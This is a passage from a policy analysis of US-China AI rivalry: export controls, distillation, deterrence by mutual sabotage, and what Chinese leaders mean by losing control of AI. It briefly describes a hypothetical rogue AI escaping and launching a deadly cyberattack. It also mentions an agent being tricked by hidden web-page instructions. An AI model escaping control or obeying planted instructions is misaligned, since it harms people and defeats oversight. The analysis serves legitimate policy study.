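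The gap between models is much smaller. Anthropic (2025) told Congress that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. By September 2026, Chinese models were as capable as American ones by some measures, according to the Los Angeles Times. Such comparisons depend on the test, since a model can match a rival in mathematics but be well behind it at long tasks. Public comparisons also leave out any models that American companies use internally but have not released.

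DeepSeek reported training the model underlying R1 on Nvidia's H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until October 2023, and Anthropic thought DeepSeek had probably bought them before then. R1 therefore does not prove that the restrictions failed. Amodei argued at the time that DeepSeek's success made export controls more important. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, that Chinese companies would stay near the frontier only if they could get many more chips.

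Nearly two years later, Chinese companies were still close behind. Defenders of the restrictions can reply that those companies had smuggled chips and rented the best American ones in Southeast Asian data centres, so the restrictions had not faced a fair test before November 2026. But that also means estimates of what the restrictions could achieve assume stricter enforcement than Washington had ever managed.

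Amodei's plan depends heavily on the size of the American lead. He says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research. An 18-month lead would allow a one-year delay, but with a six-month lead, China would overtake the United States during that year if Chinese companies kept going at full speed. If the gap in 2026 was closer to six months, the lead was too short for the pause Amodei wanted, and he would have needed Beijing's cooperation much earlier than the order of his steps implies.

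### Distillation

That calculation assumes that Chinese companies could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. In September 2026, just before Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many companies used distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly.

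Both governments have a point. Distillation, which means using a large model to train a smaller, cheaper one, is uncontroversial when a company does it with its own model. The Americans object to competitors distilling another company's model without permission.

If distillation explains much of China's progress, an American slowdown would do less harm than Amodei fears. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill. But a successful crackdown on distillation would weaken this effect, because Chinese companies would have to rely more on their own research and less on American progress.

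Access to the original models has also become a political issue. In June 2026 a suspension cut foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models. Under Aschenbrenner's bargain, Beijing would give up its own superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits of America's. Chinese officials who saw foreign customers lose access to a commercial product would have good reason to doubt that America would keep sharing those benefits.

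### Why pressure can work against a deal

Chip restrictions should make Beijing more interested in limits on AI by lowering its chances of winning the race. In the invented model, cutting the trailing state's chance of winning from 30 to 10 per cent lowers the value of the race to that state from −12 to −44, even if AI is perfectly controllable, so it should accept much worse terms. But the restrictions could also make Washington less willing to sign. In the model, the leading state's chance of winning rises from 70 to 90 per cent, and it then wants an agreement only if it puts the risk of losing control above about 30 per cent, up from 21.

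This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the United States offers a deal when it is almost certain to win. By then, the United States would have the least to gain from a deal, and Beijing would have to trust promises it could not enforce against a country with superintelligence. Amodei's plan is less vulnerable because he wants to slow down for safety, whether or not America is winning.

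Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves China permanently in second place. They want Washington to use the threat of holding China back to secure a deal that binds both countries. On this view, the restrictions are useful because the United States could agree to lift them.

If the restrictions stayed in force during a pause in training, China might come out of it further behind. Suppose both countries agreed not to train more powerful models for two years, but American companies kept buying the best chips while Chinese companies could not. The gap between the two countries' models would be no wider when the pause ended, but the United States would have far more computing power for training new ones. Beijing could reasonably ask for a limit on chips as well as on training, or for permission to buy more chips.

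Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked in the Los Angeles Times what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington wants China's help while restricting its computing power. Inspections of data centres would be especially hard to arrange, because Chinese officials might suspect the inspectors of looking for more things to restrict.

Some of the distrust comes from how Americans talk about China. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He accepts that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but thinks an appeal to shared vulnerability would work better. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war.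 Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei seeks.

Amodei published a second essay on pacing later in the year. Another American critic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewed it in December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wrote that Anthropic was racing to superintelligence to set an example of responsible practice, and that this led others to race as well.

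The distrust has spread to Chinese researchers, who used to feel they had much in common with their American colleagues. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He also expected AI to overtake him at his speciality within a year, but saw no point in slowing down because other companies would carry on. Readers overwhelmingly supported him, and state-owned media covered the post sympathetically.

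Zhang thinks Chinese analysts misread Americans such as Amodei by looking for a hidden plot or a commercial motive, when many of them sincerely believe that democracies must win. But a more accurate reading might not reassure Beijing, because people who fear for democracy may refuse a compromise that people who only wanted to sell more software would accept.

Liu and his readers don't decide Chinese policy, but an agreement on limits would need people inside the laboratories to follow the rules and report violations. They would be less likely to do so if they thought the agreement existed to keep Anthropic ahead.

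### Leverage that may not last

Restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips. Beijing wanted to do this long before 2022, but the threat of losing foreign supplies made it more urgent. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which etches the tiny circuits of the most advanced chips. According to Brussels Report, the head of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the existing machines, had said in April that China would need "many, many years" to develop one. A prototype is still a long way from reliable mass production.

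If China eventually makes enough good chips of its own, Washington will no longer be able to win concessions by offering to ease its restrictions. This favours negotiating soon, whereas Aschenbrenner's plan requires waiting until the United States is close to winning the race to superintelligence. Whether waiting makes sense depends on whether the United States gets there before China becomes independent in chips, and nobody knows which will happen first.

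Beijing has avoided the H200, which suggests that it may already see little value in an offer of some American chips. But China asked for high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and its companies spent heavily on renting Nvidia's best chips abroad. Beijing probably still wants the most advanced hardware but doesn't want its own chipmakers to lose customers to an older model that Washington could withdraw again.

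A president might also be unable to keep a promise to lift chip restrictions. In February 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, was planning a bill with the Republican Jim Banks to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were likely to push for stricter controls once the new Congress met in January 2027. A law would make the restrictions harder to evade, but a president would need Congress's approval to lift them in return for Chinese limits on AI.

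### What the Cold War suggests

Amodei's essay mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. Their history partly supports each side of the argument over chip restrictions. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and bombers, and Moscow refused because it was behind. The talks began in 1969, when the Soviets had almost caught up in long-range missiles. This is what one would expect if Goldstein and Salib are right.

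Soviet leaders resisted limits on missile defences in 1967, but they became keener once the United States began building a system that they expected to be better than theirs, and the two countries agreed to limits in 1972. The Soviets walked out of other arms talks in 1983 after American missiles arrived in Western Europe. They returned in 1985 and signed a treaty two years later that eliminated those missiles and their own equivalents. Historians disagree about how much of this reversal was due to American pressure and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

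In the cases where pressure may have worked, the United States was prepared to give up or limit the weapons that created the pressure. The comparable offer in AI would be to lift or loosen chip restrictions in return for limits on AI. Amodei's essay did not propose this trade.

### An offer that would test both claims

Washington could learn a good deal about whether Beijing would negotiate by saying what it wants in return for relaxing chip restrictions. It might offer to relax specific restrictions in stages if both countries accepted the same verified limits on training their most powerful models. The stages would matter because Beijing could break its promise after the chips were delivered, and Washington could not take them back.

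If Beijing refused even to discuss such an offer, its complaint that containment prevents cooperation would look much weaker. If it agreed, the restrictions would have proved useful as leverage, but Beijing would also have been right that they stood in the way. If it made a counteroffer, a demand for equal ceilings would fit its stated principle, while a demand for chips without any inspection would suggest that it mainly wanted to catch up.

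Without an offer, the November rule will be a weaker test. If Amodei and Aschenbrenner are right, Chinese models should fall further behind as companies lose access to rented chips, and Chinese negotiators should start showing interest in limits. If Beijing is right about the effect of containment, it is likely to cut back its cooperation on safety and spend more on domestic chips. Its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire in late November, and the wider trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Beijing has retaliated by restricting minerals before and kept talking about AI, so doing only that again would reveal little, but refusing to continue the AI dialogue because of chips would be new.

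## The view that Beijing would threaten or attack a rival close to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to start negotiating once the United States was clearly about to build superintelligence first. Other American writers think Beijing might try to wreck the American project instead. Chinese leaders who believed that an American superintelligence would end their rule might consider sabotage, or even war, less dangerous than waiting. If each government expected the other to attack for this reason, both might hold back from building a superintelligence, even without an agreement or mutual trust.

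### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself.

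Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend this view in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might find a way to neutralise their nuclear arsenals. American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, for example. The state might also lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger its rivals too. Either possibility gives those rivals a reason to stop the project early. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A small lead could then grow very quickly.

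A state that wanted to stop a rival would escalate in steps. It would already be spying on the rival. It might then secretly corrupt a training run, launch open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. Beyond that, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Starting with milder steps gives the rival several chances to back down.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney treats China as the attacker and describes a longer escalation ladder. Its steps include hiring American criminals to cut data cables, assassinating leading researchers, and exploding nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the United States. He thinks each step up is much less likely than the one before.

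MAIM relies on the threat of a preventive attack, whereas nuclear deterrence under MAD relies on the threat of retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. To carry out a MAIM threat, Beijing would have to strike a country that had not attacked it, over a project that most people might regard as ordinary business.

### Where the line would be

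In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing a line, and the threatening state must be able to explain and monitor that line. The threatening state also needs the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival's leaders must care about what they stand to gain or lose.

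Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest problem is the line that would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at a recursion in which thousands of AI systems develop better AI, which he expects would take months and be visible to other states. Abecassis replies that this is the last possible moment to react. A recursion also has no obvious starting point. Rendall and colleagues say its early stages have arguably arrived, because AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering. An American company could gradually automate nearly all its research without ever giving Beijing a clear reason to attack.

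Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work even if it doesn't specify exactly what would trigger it. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how devastating the attack would have to be, but the threat still seems to deter rivals.

But governments don't routinely shut down other countries' power grids, so rivals can easily avoid coming close to doing so. AI companies, by contrast, automate their research because it saves time and money. If China's warning were vague, they might not know what to stop doing, and a president who thought it was a bluff might not tell them to stop.

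### Seeing a breakthrough in time

Beijing would also need to know that a breakthrough was coming. The limited security at AI companies would help its spies find out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that these companies generally reach only the second or third of five security levels, the fifth of which would withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states.

Even with stolen documents, Beijing might not know how dangerous a model was. Abecassis points out that even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after training. Chinese analysts would have to make the same judgement from abroad, with less information.

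Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that states could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because Beijing could not credibly threaten to punish activity it could not see. It would have to threaten other targets, such as American property unconnected with AI, and Washington might well treat that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think ordinary espionage would be enough at first and inspections could come later.

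China's doubts about AGI could matter more than the quality of its spying. Delaney warns that if those doubts are mistaken, an American breakthrough could take Beijing by surprise. So China's doubts, which make it less likely to race, could also reduce the chance that it strikes.

Mistaken intelligence could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that fires missiles at a data centre because it wrongly concludes that its rival is training its most advanced AI there.

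### Whether sabotage would work

Sabotage might only slow a project down. Engineers who discovered a corrupted training run could go back to an earlier copy of the model. Abecassis also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has watched, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed development but never stopped it. He admits the sample is small.

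In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that a government could rebuild a ruined data centre, move training elsewhere, or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground, and that protecting them would take money and time away from research.

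Both sides could be right, because deterrence may work at first and weaken later. A few enormous data centres are good targets, but better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same work with less hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI without permanently stopping it. That is close to what Hendrycks and Khoja want from MAIM, which they hope will hold for some years while governments build something more stable.

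Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a more basic objection in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or carries on and suffers sabotage, so the threat of sabotage alone gives it little reason to stop. This is why the risk of war matters so much in the invented model.

Suppose the leading state is about to build superintelligence and both states put the chance of losing control of it, c, at 10 per cent. Completing the project is worth 70 to the leading state and −74 to the trailing one. If the trailing state attacks and the sabotage works, nobody gets superintelligence and both receive 0. But any attack might also start a war, which would lower each state's payoff by a further 500.

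| Chance that sabotage works | The trailing state will attack if the chance of war is below | The leading state will stop if the chance of war is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.0% | 11.2% |
| 50% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| 80% | 11.8% | 2.8% |

If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of working and an attack has a 5 per cent chance of starting a war, the trailing state is willing to attack. The leading state knows this and stops, so no attack takes place. If sabotage has only a 20 per cent chance of working, the leading state does not stop at any level of war risk. The trailing state attacks if that risk is below 3 per cent, but if it is higher, its threat to attack is a bluff.

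The two states might also disagree about whether sabotage would work. Suppose both put the chance of war at 5 per cent, but the leading state thinks its data centres are well protected and the trailing state thinks they are vulnerable. The leading state will carry on and the trailing state will attack. Deterrence then fails even though both governments are acting sensibly given what they believe.

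Amodei and others want better security in American laboratories to protect model weights from Chinese theft, but the same defences would make covert sabotage harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if cyberattacks and other sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only option left. Delaney accordingly suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity and favour putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. An American president would find either policy hard to defend.

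### Would Beijing risk a nuclear war?

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. They cite a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the possibility of American domination to a serious chance of nuclear war.

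History gives some support to this view, and in one case China was the potential target. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and sounded out Moscow about helping. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The Americans held back even though China was much weaker and had no nuclear weapons, and nobody doubted the technology's power.

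However, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself rapidly.

Whether Beijing would threaten or attack a rival would depend largely on whether it trusted its nuclear weapons to survive. If Chinese leaders thought an American superintelligence could find their submarines and mobile launchers, they might want to act before it did. But the political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If Beijing agreed with him, it would have much less need to attack.

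Beijing would also have less drastic options. It could steal the American model, copy its abilities through distillation, or try to stay close behind. Any of these might prevent the United States from gaining a decisive advantage, which depends more on the gap between the two countries than on who finishes first. Stealing a model would not close the gap if China had too few chips to run it on a large scale, so stricter chip restrictions could make theft less useful and sabotage more tempting.

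### What Chinese sources say

The case that Beijing would attack rests mostly on American reasoning about what a rational rival would do. Hendrycks and Khoja write that we should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones, but they cite no Chinese analyst who says so. Delaney drew mainly on the original paper, critics at three American research organisations, and Hendrycks and Khoja's reply. The debate has included little Chinese military or scholarly writing about sabotaging a rival's superintelligence, and Beijing has not publicly threatened to do so.

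Beijing's silence is weak evidence that it has no secret plans for sabotage, since a government with such plans would have good reason to keep quiet. It is much better evidence that Beijing has no policy of deterrence, because deterrence works only if rivals know about the threat.

Beijing announces other red lines when it wants foreigners to know about them, but it has issued no warning about AI comparable to the one about Taiwan. Its Anti-Secession Law of 2005 authorises force if Taiwan secedes, if major events lead towards secession, or if peaceful unification becomes impossible. The last two conditions are vague, but it is well known that China might fight over Taiwan.

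China's military thinking allows for threatening a rival that is close to superintelligence. Its strategists use the word *weishe* (威慑), usually translated as "deterrence", for threats meant to force an opponent to act as well as those meant to stop it from acting. A threat meant to make the United States open its laboratories to inspection would fit that meaning. Beijing has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but this would not rule out cyberattacks or conventional missile strikes.

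China's conduct also provides some evidence for this view. In February 2024 American security agencies said that hackers working for the Chinese state had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport companies so that they could disrupt these services in a crisis. Beijing denied it. If the agencies were right, China has already prepared attacks that could cut the power to American data centres, although it probably had a war over Taiwan in mind.

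### Taiwan

China could slow American AI by attacking Taiwan, without attacking the United States itself. Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years, and Taiwan's factories are the most obvious weak point. A Chinese blockade would deprive American companies of most of their new chips.

Closing Taiwan's chip factories would do little about the chips American laboratories already had. If a laboratory were three months from superintelligence, the closure would probably come too late. Beijing would have to act years earlier, when it would be much less sure that the danger was real. Capturing the factories would not give China an immediate supply of chips, because production depends on foreign equipment, materials and engineers.

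Beijing therefore seems unlikely to invade Taiwan mainly to stop American AI. Rendall and colleagues argue, more plausibly, that an AI race would increase existing tensions and could help turn a crisis over the island into a war. Chip restrictions might add to the danger because China would have less to lose if Taiwan's chip factories closed.

A war that began over Taiwan could spread to AI projects. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centres would seem much less outlandish once China and the United States were fighting. Chinese leaders would have to weigh such a strike in peacetime against the risk of starting a war, but they would already have taken much of that risk if they were at war over Taiwan.

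Taiwan also complicates Abecassis's remedy. He wants states to draw their lines much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, because these are easier to observe than a model's abilities. But American companies get most of their advanced chips from Taiwan. If Beijing drew its line at chipmaking, it would be threatening Taiwan, which the United States already tries to deter it from attacking. If it drew the line at large data centres, American companies would already be well past it, and persuading them to close data centres would be harder than persuading them not to build them.

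### An agreement under threat of war

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) imagine how a threat might lead to an agreement. They call the scenario plausible but not necessarily what they expect.

The scenario begins in early 2026, when an American company working with the government builds an AI that can do almost any job a person can do remotely. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and nobody steals the model. Beijing fears that the Americans will use it to build something far more capable, and threatens war if they continue. To avoid a possible nuclear exchange, the two governments agree to slow American development and let China verify the slowdown. Because China has little computing power, the monitoring applies mostly to the United States. The agreement might also give China a share of the economic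 benefits, or access to the previous generation of American models.

In early 2026, no AI of that kind was known to exist, and China made no public threat of war over AI. But the share of chips was realistic, since a later estimate put the United States' share at about 75 per cent.

Scher and Thiergart say elsewhere in their report that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least for a while, if strict export controls and good security kept the most advanced AI in American hands. Washington could then regulate its own companies without worrying about foreign ones. In the scenario, the United States has that lead, and it provokes Beijing's threat. A lead that made China's cooperation unnecessary for safety could also frighten China into demanding an agreement.

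For the threat to work, Beijing would have to learn about the AI and understand what it could do, and Washington would have to believe that Beijing was willing to fight. Wildeford and Delaney think a president might take the threat for a bluff, or fear looking weak. They describe another American strategy of promising massive retaliation, protecting the data centres, and hiding how far development has progressed. They consider it risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines. A president who followed it would make Beijing less certain about the things that might reassure it.

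The terms would also cause problems, because Beijing has spent years asking for equal treatment in AI and would now be demanding much more inspection of the Americans than of itself. Washington might accept this while China had too few chips to race. As China acquired more, American officials would want to inspect Chinese data centres too, and Beijing would have to decide whether the equal treatment it had asked for included equal inspections. The two sides would also have little time to prepare. Scher and Thiergart say that most technical verification methods still need years of development, so the two sides would probably have to begin by sending inspectors into data centres.

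In another of their scenarios, both countries are running national AI projects when a rogue AI escapes and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. The two governments then reach a more balanced agreement, which restricts the size of new training runs. Each still fears that the other will cheat, so both accept monitoring. Both governments have a reason to want limits because they both fear AI. A threat of war gives the leading state a reason to sign, but also to leave as soon as it can protect its data centres.

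### Agreement, war or neither

Delaney gives rough odds for the main steps. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three will happen.

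His figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which is the most direct route to a major war. In the remaining 58 per cent of cases, China either doesn't foresee the danger or doesn't mount a serious attack. These are one researcher's guesses, and he acknowledges that the steps affect one another. For example, Beijing is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to fight back.

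As of the end of 2026, Beijing seems most likely to neither threaten nor attack a rival close to superintelligence. It has not announced a red line, many of its advisers doubt that superintelligence is near, and it has responded to American advances with complaints, trade measures and requests for talks. Its behaviour could change quickly if an American company visibly began recursive self-improvement, with AI systems building more capable successors, because Chinese leaders would have much less reason to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

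A slow and visible breakthrough would give the best chance of an agreement, because Beijing would have time to explain what it could not tolerate and Washington could find out whether it was serious. If the breakthrough were sudden or secret, Chinese leaders would have to choose between attacking on poor information and holding back despite the risk. Tested inspection methods would help in either case, since a government that could check what its rival was doing would have an alternative to attacking.

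Some RAND researchers want to make a breakthrough less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, and draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. If Beijing were confident that it could survive an American lead, it would have less reason to attack. It would also have less reason to sign an agreement on limits, unless it feared losing control of AI.

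An agreement between the United States and China might not remove the danger of attack, because other nuclear powers could feel threatened too. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a superintelligence project, since Russia has little hope of competing in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might even prefer a preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their best models. If the United States and China agreed to build superintelligence slowly together, Russia would face two rivals with a decisive advantage instead of one.

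## What Chinese leaders mean by losing control of AI

Chinese leaders would have more reason to accept limits on AI if they thought people could lose control of it. Xi warned of this publicly in July 2026, but the word he used, *shikong* (失控), is an everyday one that can describe a skidding car or a riot. Earlier official statements and Chinese regulators' responses to the danger help to show what he meant.

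### The official record

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, warned the World Economic Forum in Davos against unrestrained competition in AI (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). He compared safety to a car's brakes, which a driver has to trust before pressing the accelerator. This comparison implies that China will keep speeding up its AI development.

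Xi led a Politburo study session on AI that April. According to the official summary, he called the risks unprecedented and asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He had used the same three adjectives at the 2018 session, four years before ChatGPT, so they don't show that he had started to worry about far more powerful systems.

Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo at the April session, was more specific when he spoke at the World AI Conference three months later. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025), he said that AI was showing an ability to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that rushing to deploy AI might give a country a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. If he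 told the Politburo the same thing in April, its members heard a warning about losing control of AI from an expert the party had chosen. But the official summary doesn't record his lecture, and only one slide of his July talk dealt with safety and governance.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who often warns that AI could escape human control, also visited Shanghai that July. He met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official account of their meeting mentions safety only in general terms.

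Top leaders began to use the phrase "loss of control" in 2026. Xi raised it at a Politburo session in January, but he was discussing future technologies in general, according to Arcesati in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum that Stanford University's DigiChina project held on his July speech. In June, Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Dalian that humanity could end up "losing control" of AI if governments delayed regulation, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026). Arcesati says Xi's speech in Shanghai on 17 July was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI specifically.

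The official bilingual text of that speech is *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). In English, Xi asks governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the Chinese, he says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly such measures must improve (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). He also says that faster progress requires governments to judge more precisely how strictly to regulate AI, which implies that they could regulate too much as well as too little. MIRI cites this passage as a warning that AI could escape human control, but leaves out the part about judging regulation precisely.

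Earlier in the speech Xi asked his audience to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks come from within an AI system, such as from a design flaw, while secondary risks come from its effects on the world, such as unemployment. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to deal with both, so that AI would be "always under human control". He did not propose a pause or a ceiling on development. Right after calling for these measures, he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a standard Chinese complaint about American chip restrictions.

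The foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the phrase about human control but omits the sentence about loss of control. This is weak evidence that the ministry wanted to play down the warning, because it also published the full speech and cut much else from the summary.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in a September 2026 essay about people using AI against China. He feared that hostile forces would use deepfakes and automated accounts for "cognitive warfare", and that AI would help hackers find flaws in software and help foreign spies collect data, The Business Times reported in *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. The newspaper's account doesn't mention any fear of AI disobeying its developers. In April, Chen had listed six kinds of threat to China in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical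 journal, including foreign-backed subversion, espionage and the technology contest between great powers, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026). His focus on hostile uses of AI may reflect his job more than the leadership's view of AI.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). An official who promises AI *anquan* could mean that AI will obey its users, that hackers won't steal its data, or that it won't criticise the party.

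In July, Xi used *anquan* to mean both safety and security, in his call to keep AI controllable and in his complaint about national security. When he asked how to ensure *anquan* once algorithms take part in decisions, the official translators wrote "security". *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), a machine translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, has "safety". The official English also says China will make AI "safe, secure and controllable", although the second Chinese adjective means "reliable". A reader of the English might therefore think Xi had carefully separated safety from security, though he used one word for both.

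The Chinese government's response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular in early 2026, shows how much *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, can cover. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database in February that some versions had security flaws. In March the national cybersecurity emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the program into leaking data, and that it might misinterpret what its user wanted. A week later the Ministry of State Security warned that the program could spread misinformation, in a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" named after OpenClaw's mascot. Of these concerns, only misinterpreting the user comes close to AI acting against human intentions.

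"Controllable" is just as ambiguous. Arcesati points out that in Chinese policy it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In *AI Safety in China #20* (2025), Concordia AI interpreted the slogan "safe, reliable and controllable" in an official's essay as a hint of concern about losing control of AI. That interpretation seems weak, since an official who only wanted China to stop depending on foreign chips could have used the same slogan.

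### What *shikong* could cover

The Chinese literature on AI has no settled definition of loss of control either, according to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) from Tsinghua CISS, the centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. The glossary gives the term two dimensions. The first is that something stops working according to the rules or people's wishes, and the second is that people lose the ability to operate and manage it. The disaster that Tegmark fears involves both, while a chatbot that invents a court case fits only the first, because its developers can still switch it off.

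Arcesati thinks Xi probably used *shikong* to mean AI systems misbehaving, and nobody in the DigiChina forum reads it as social or political disorder. She thinks his reference to inherent risks may show concern about flaws in how developers design models, but she finds it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. She takes an essay in the party's top theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, as a sign that the party has a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power. On that view, officials could lose control even to AI that did exactly what they told it, if they let it make too many of their decisions.

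Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, is more interested in why Xi raised the subject. Officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, she says. Now that those models are close to the frontier, she says, the leadership has to show foreigners that it shares their concerns, especially in countries where it wants people to use Chinese AI. She leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China takes the change more seriously as a guide to policy, and expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

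Losing control of AI could include the party losing control of what AI tells citizens, if officials count keeping chatbots' answers politically acceptable as part of safety. The evidence for this political reading comes from outside the forum, from how officials use *anquan* (safety) and what the state security ministry fears. But Xi was speaking to foreign leaders about "human control", which would be an odd way to refer to censorship.

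Chinese leaders most likely use "losing control of AI" to mean both AI escaping its makers and threats to the state, with different officials stressing different parts. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, combined the two in a commentary on government-backed safety guidelines. According to China Daily's summary, he said the guidelines were meant to protect "national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity". Wang is not a leader, but the Cyberspace Administration published his commentary on its website.

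The distinction matters in negotiations because the American government shares only some of these fears. It might help prevent AI from escaping human control, but it is unlikely to promise that American chatbots will comply with Chinese censorship.

### What regulators told visitors

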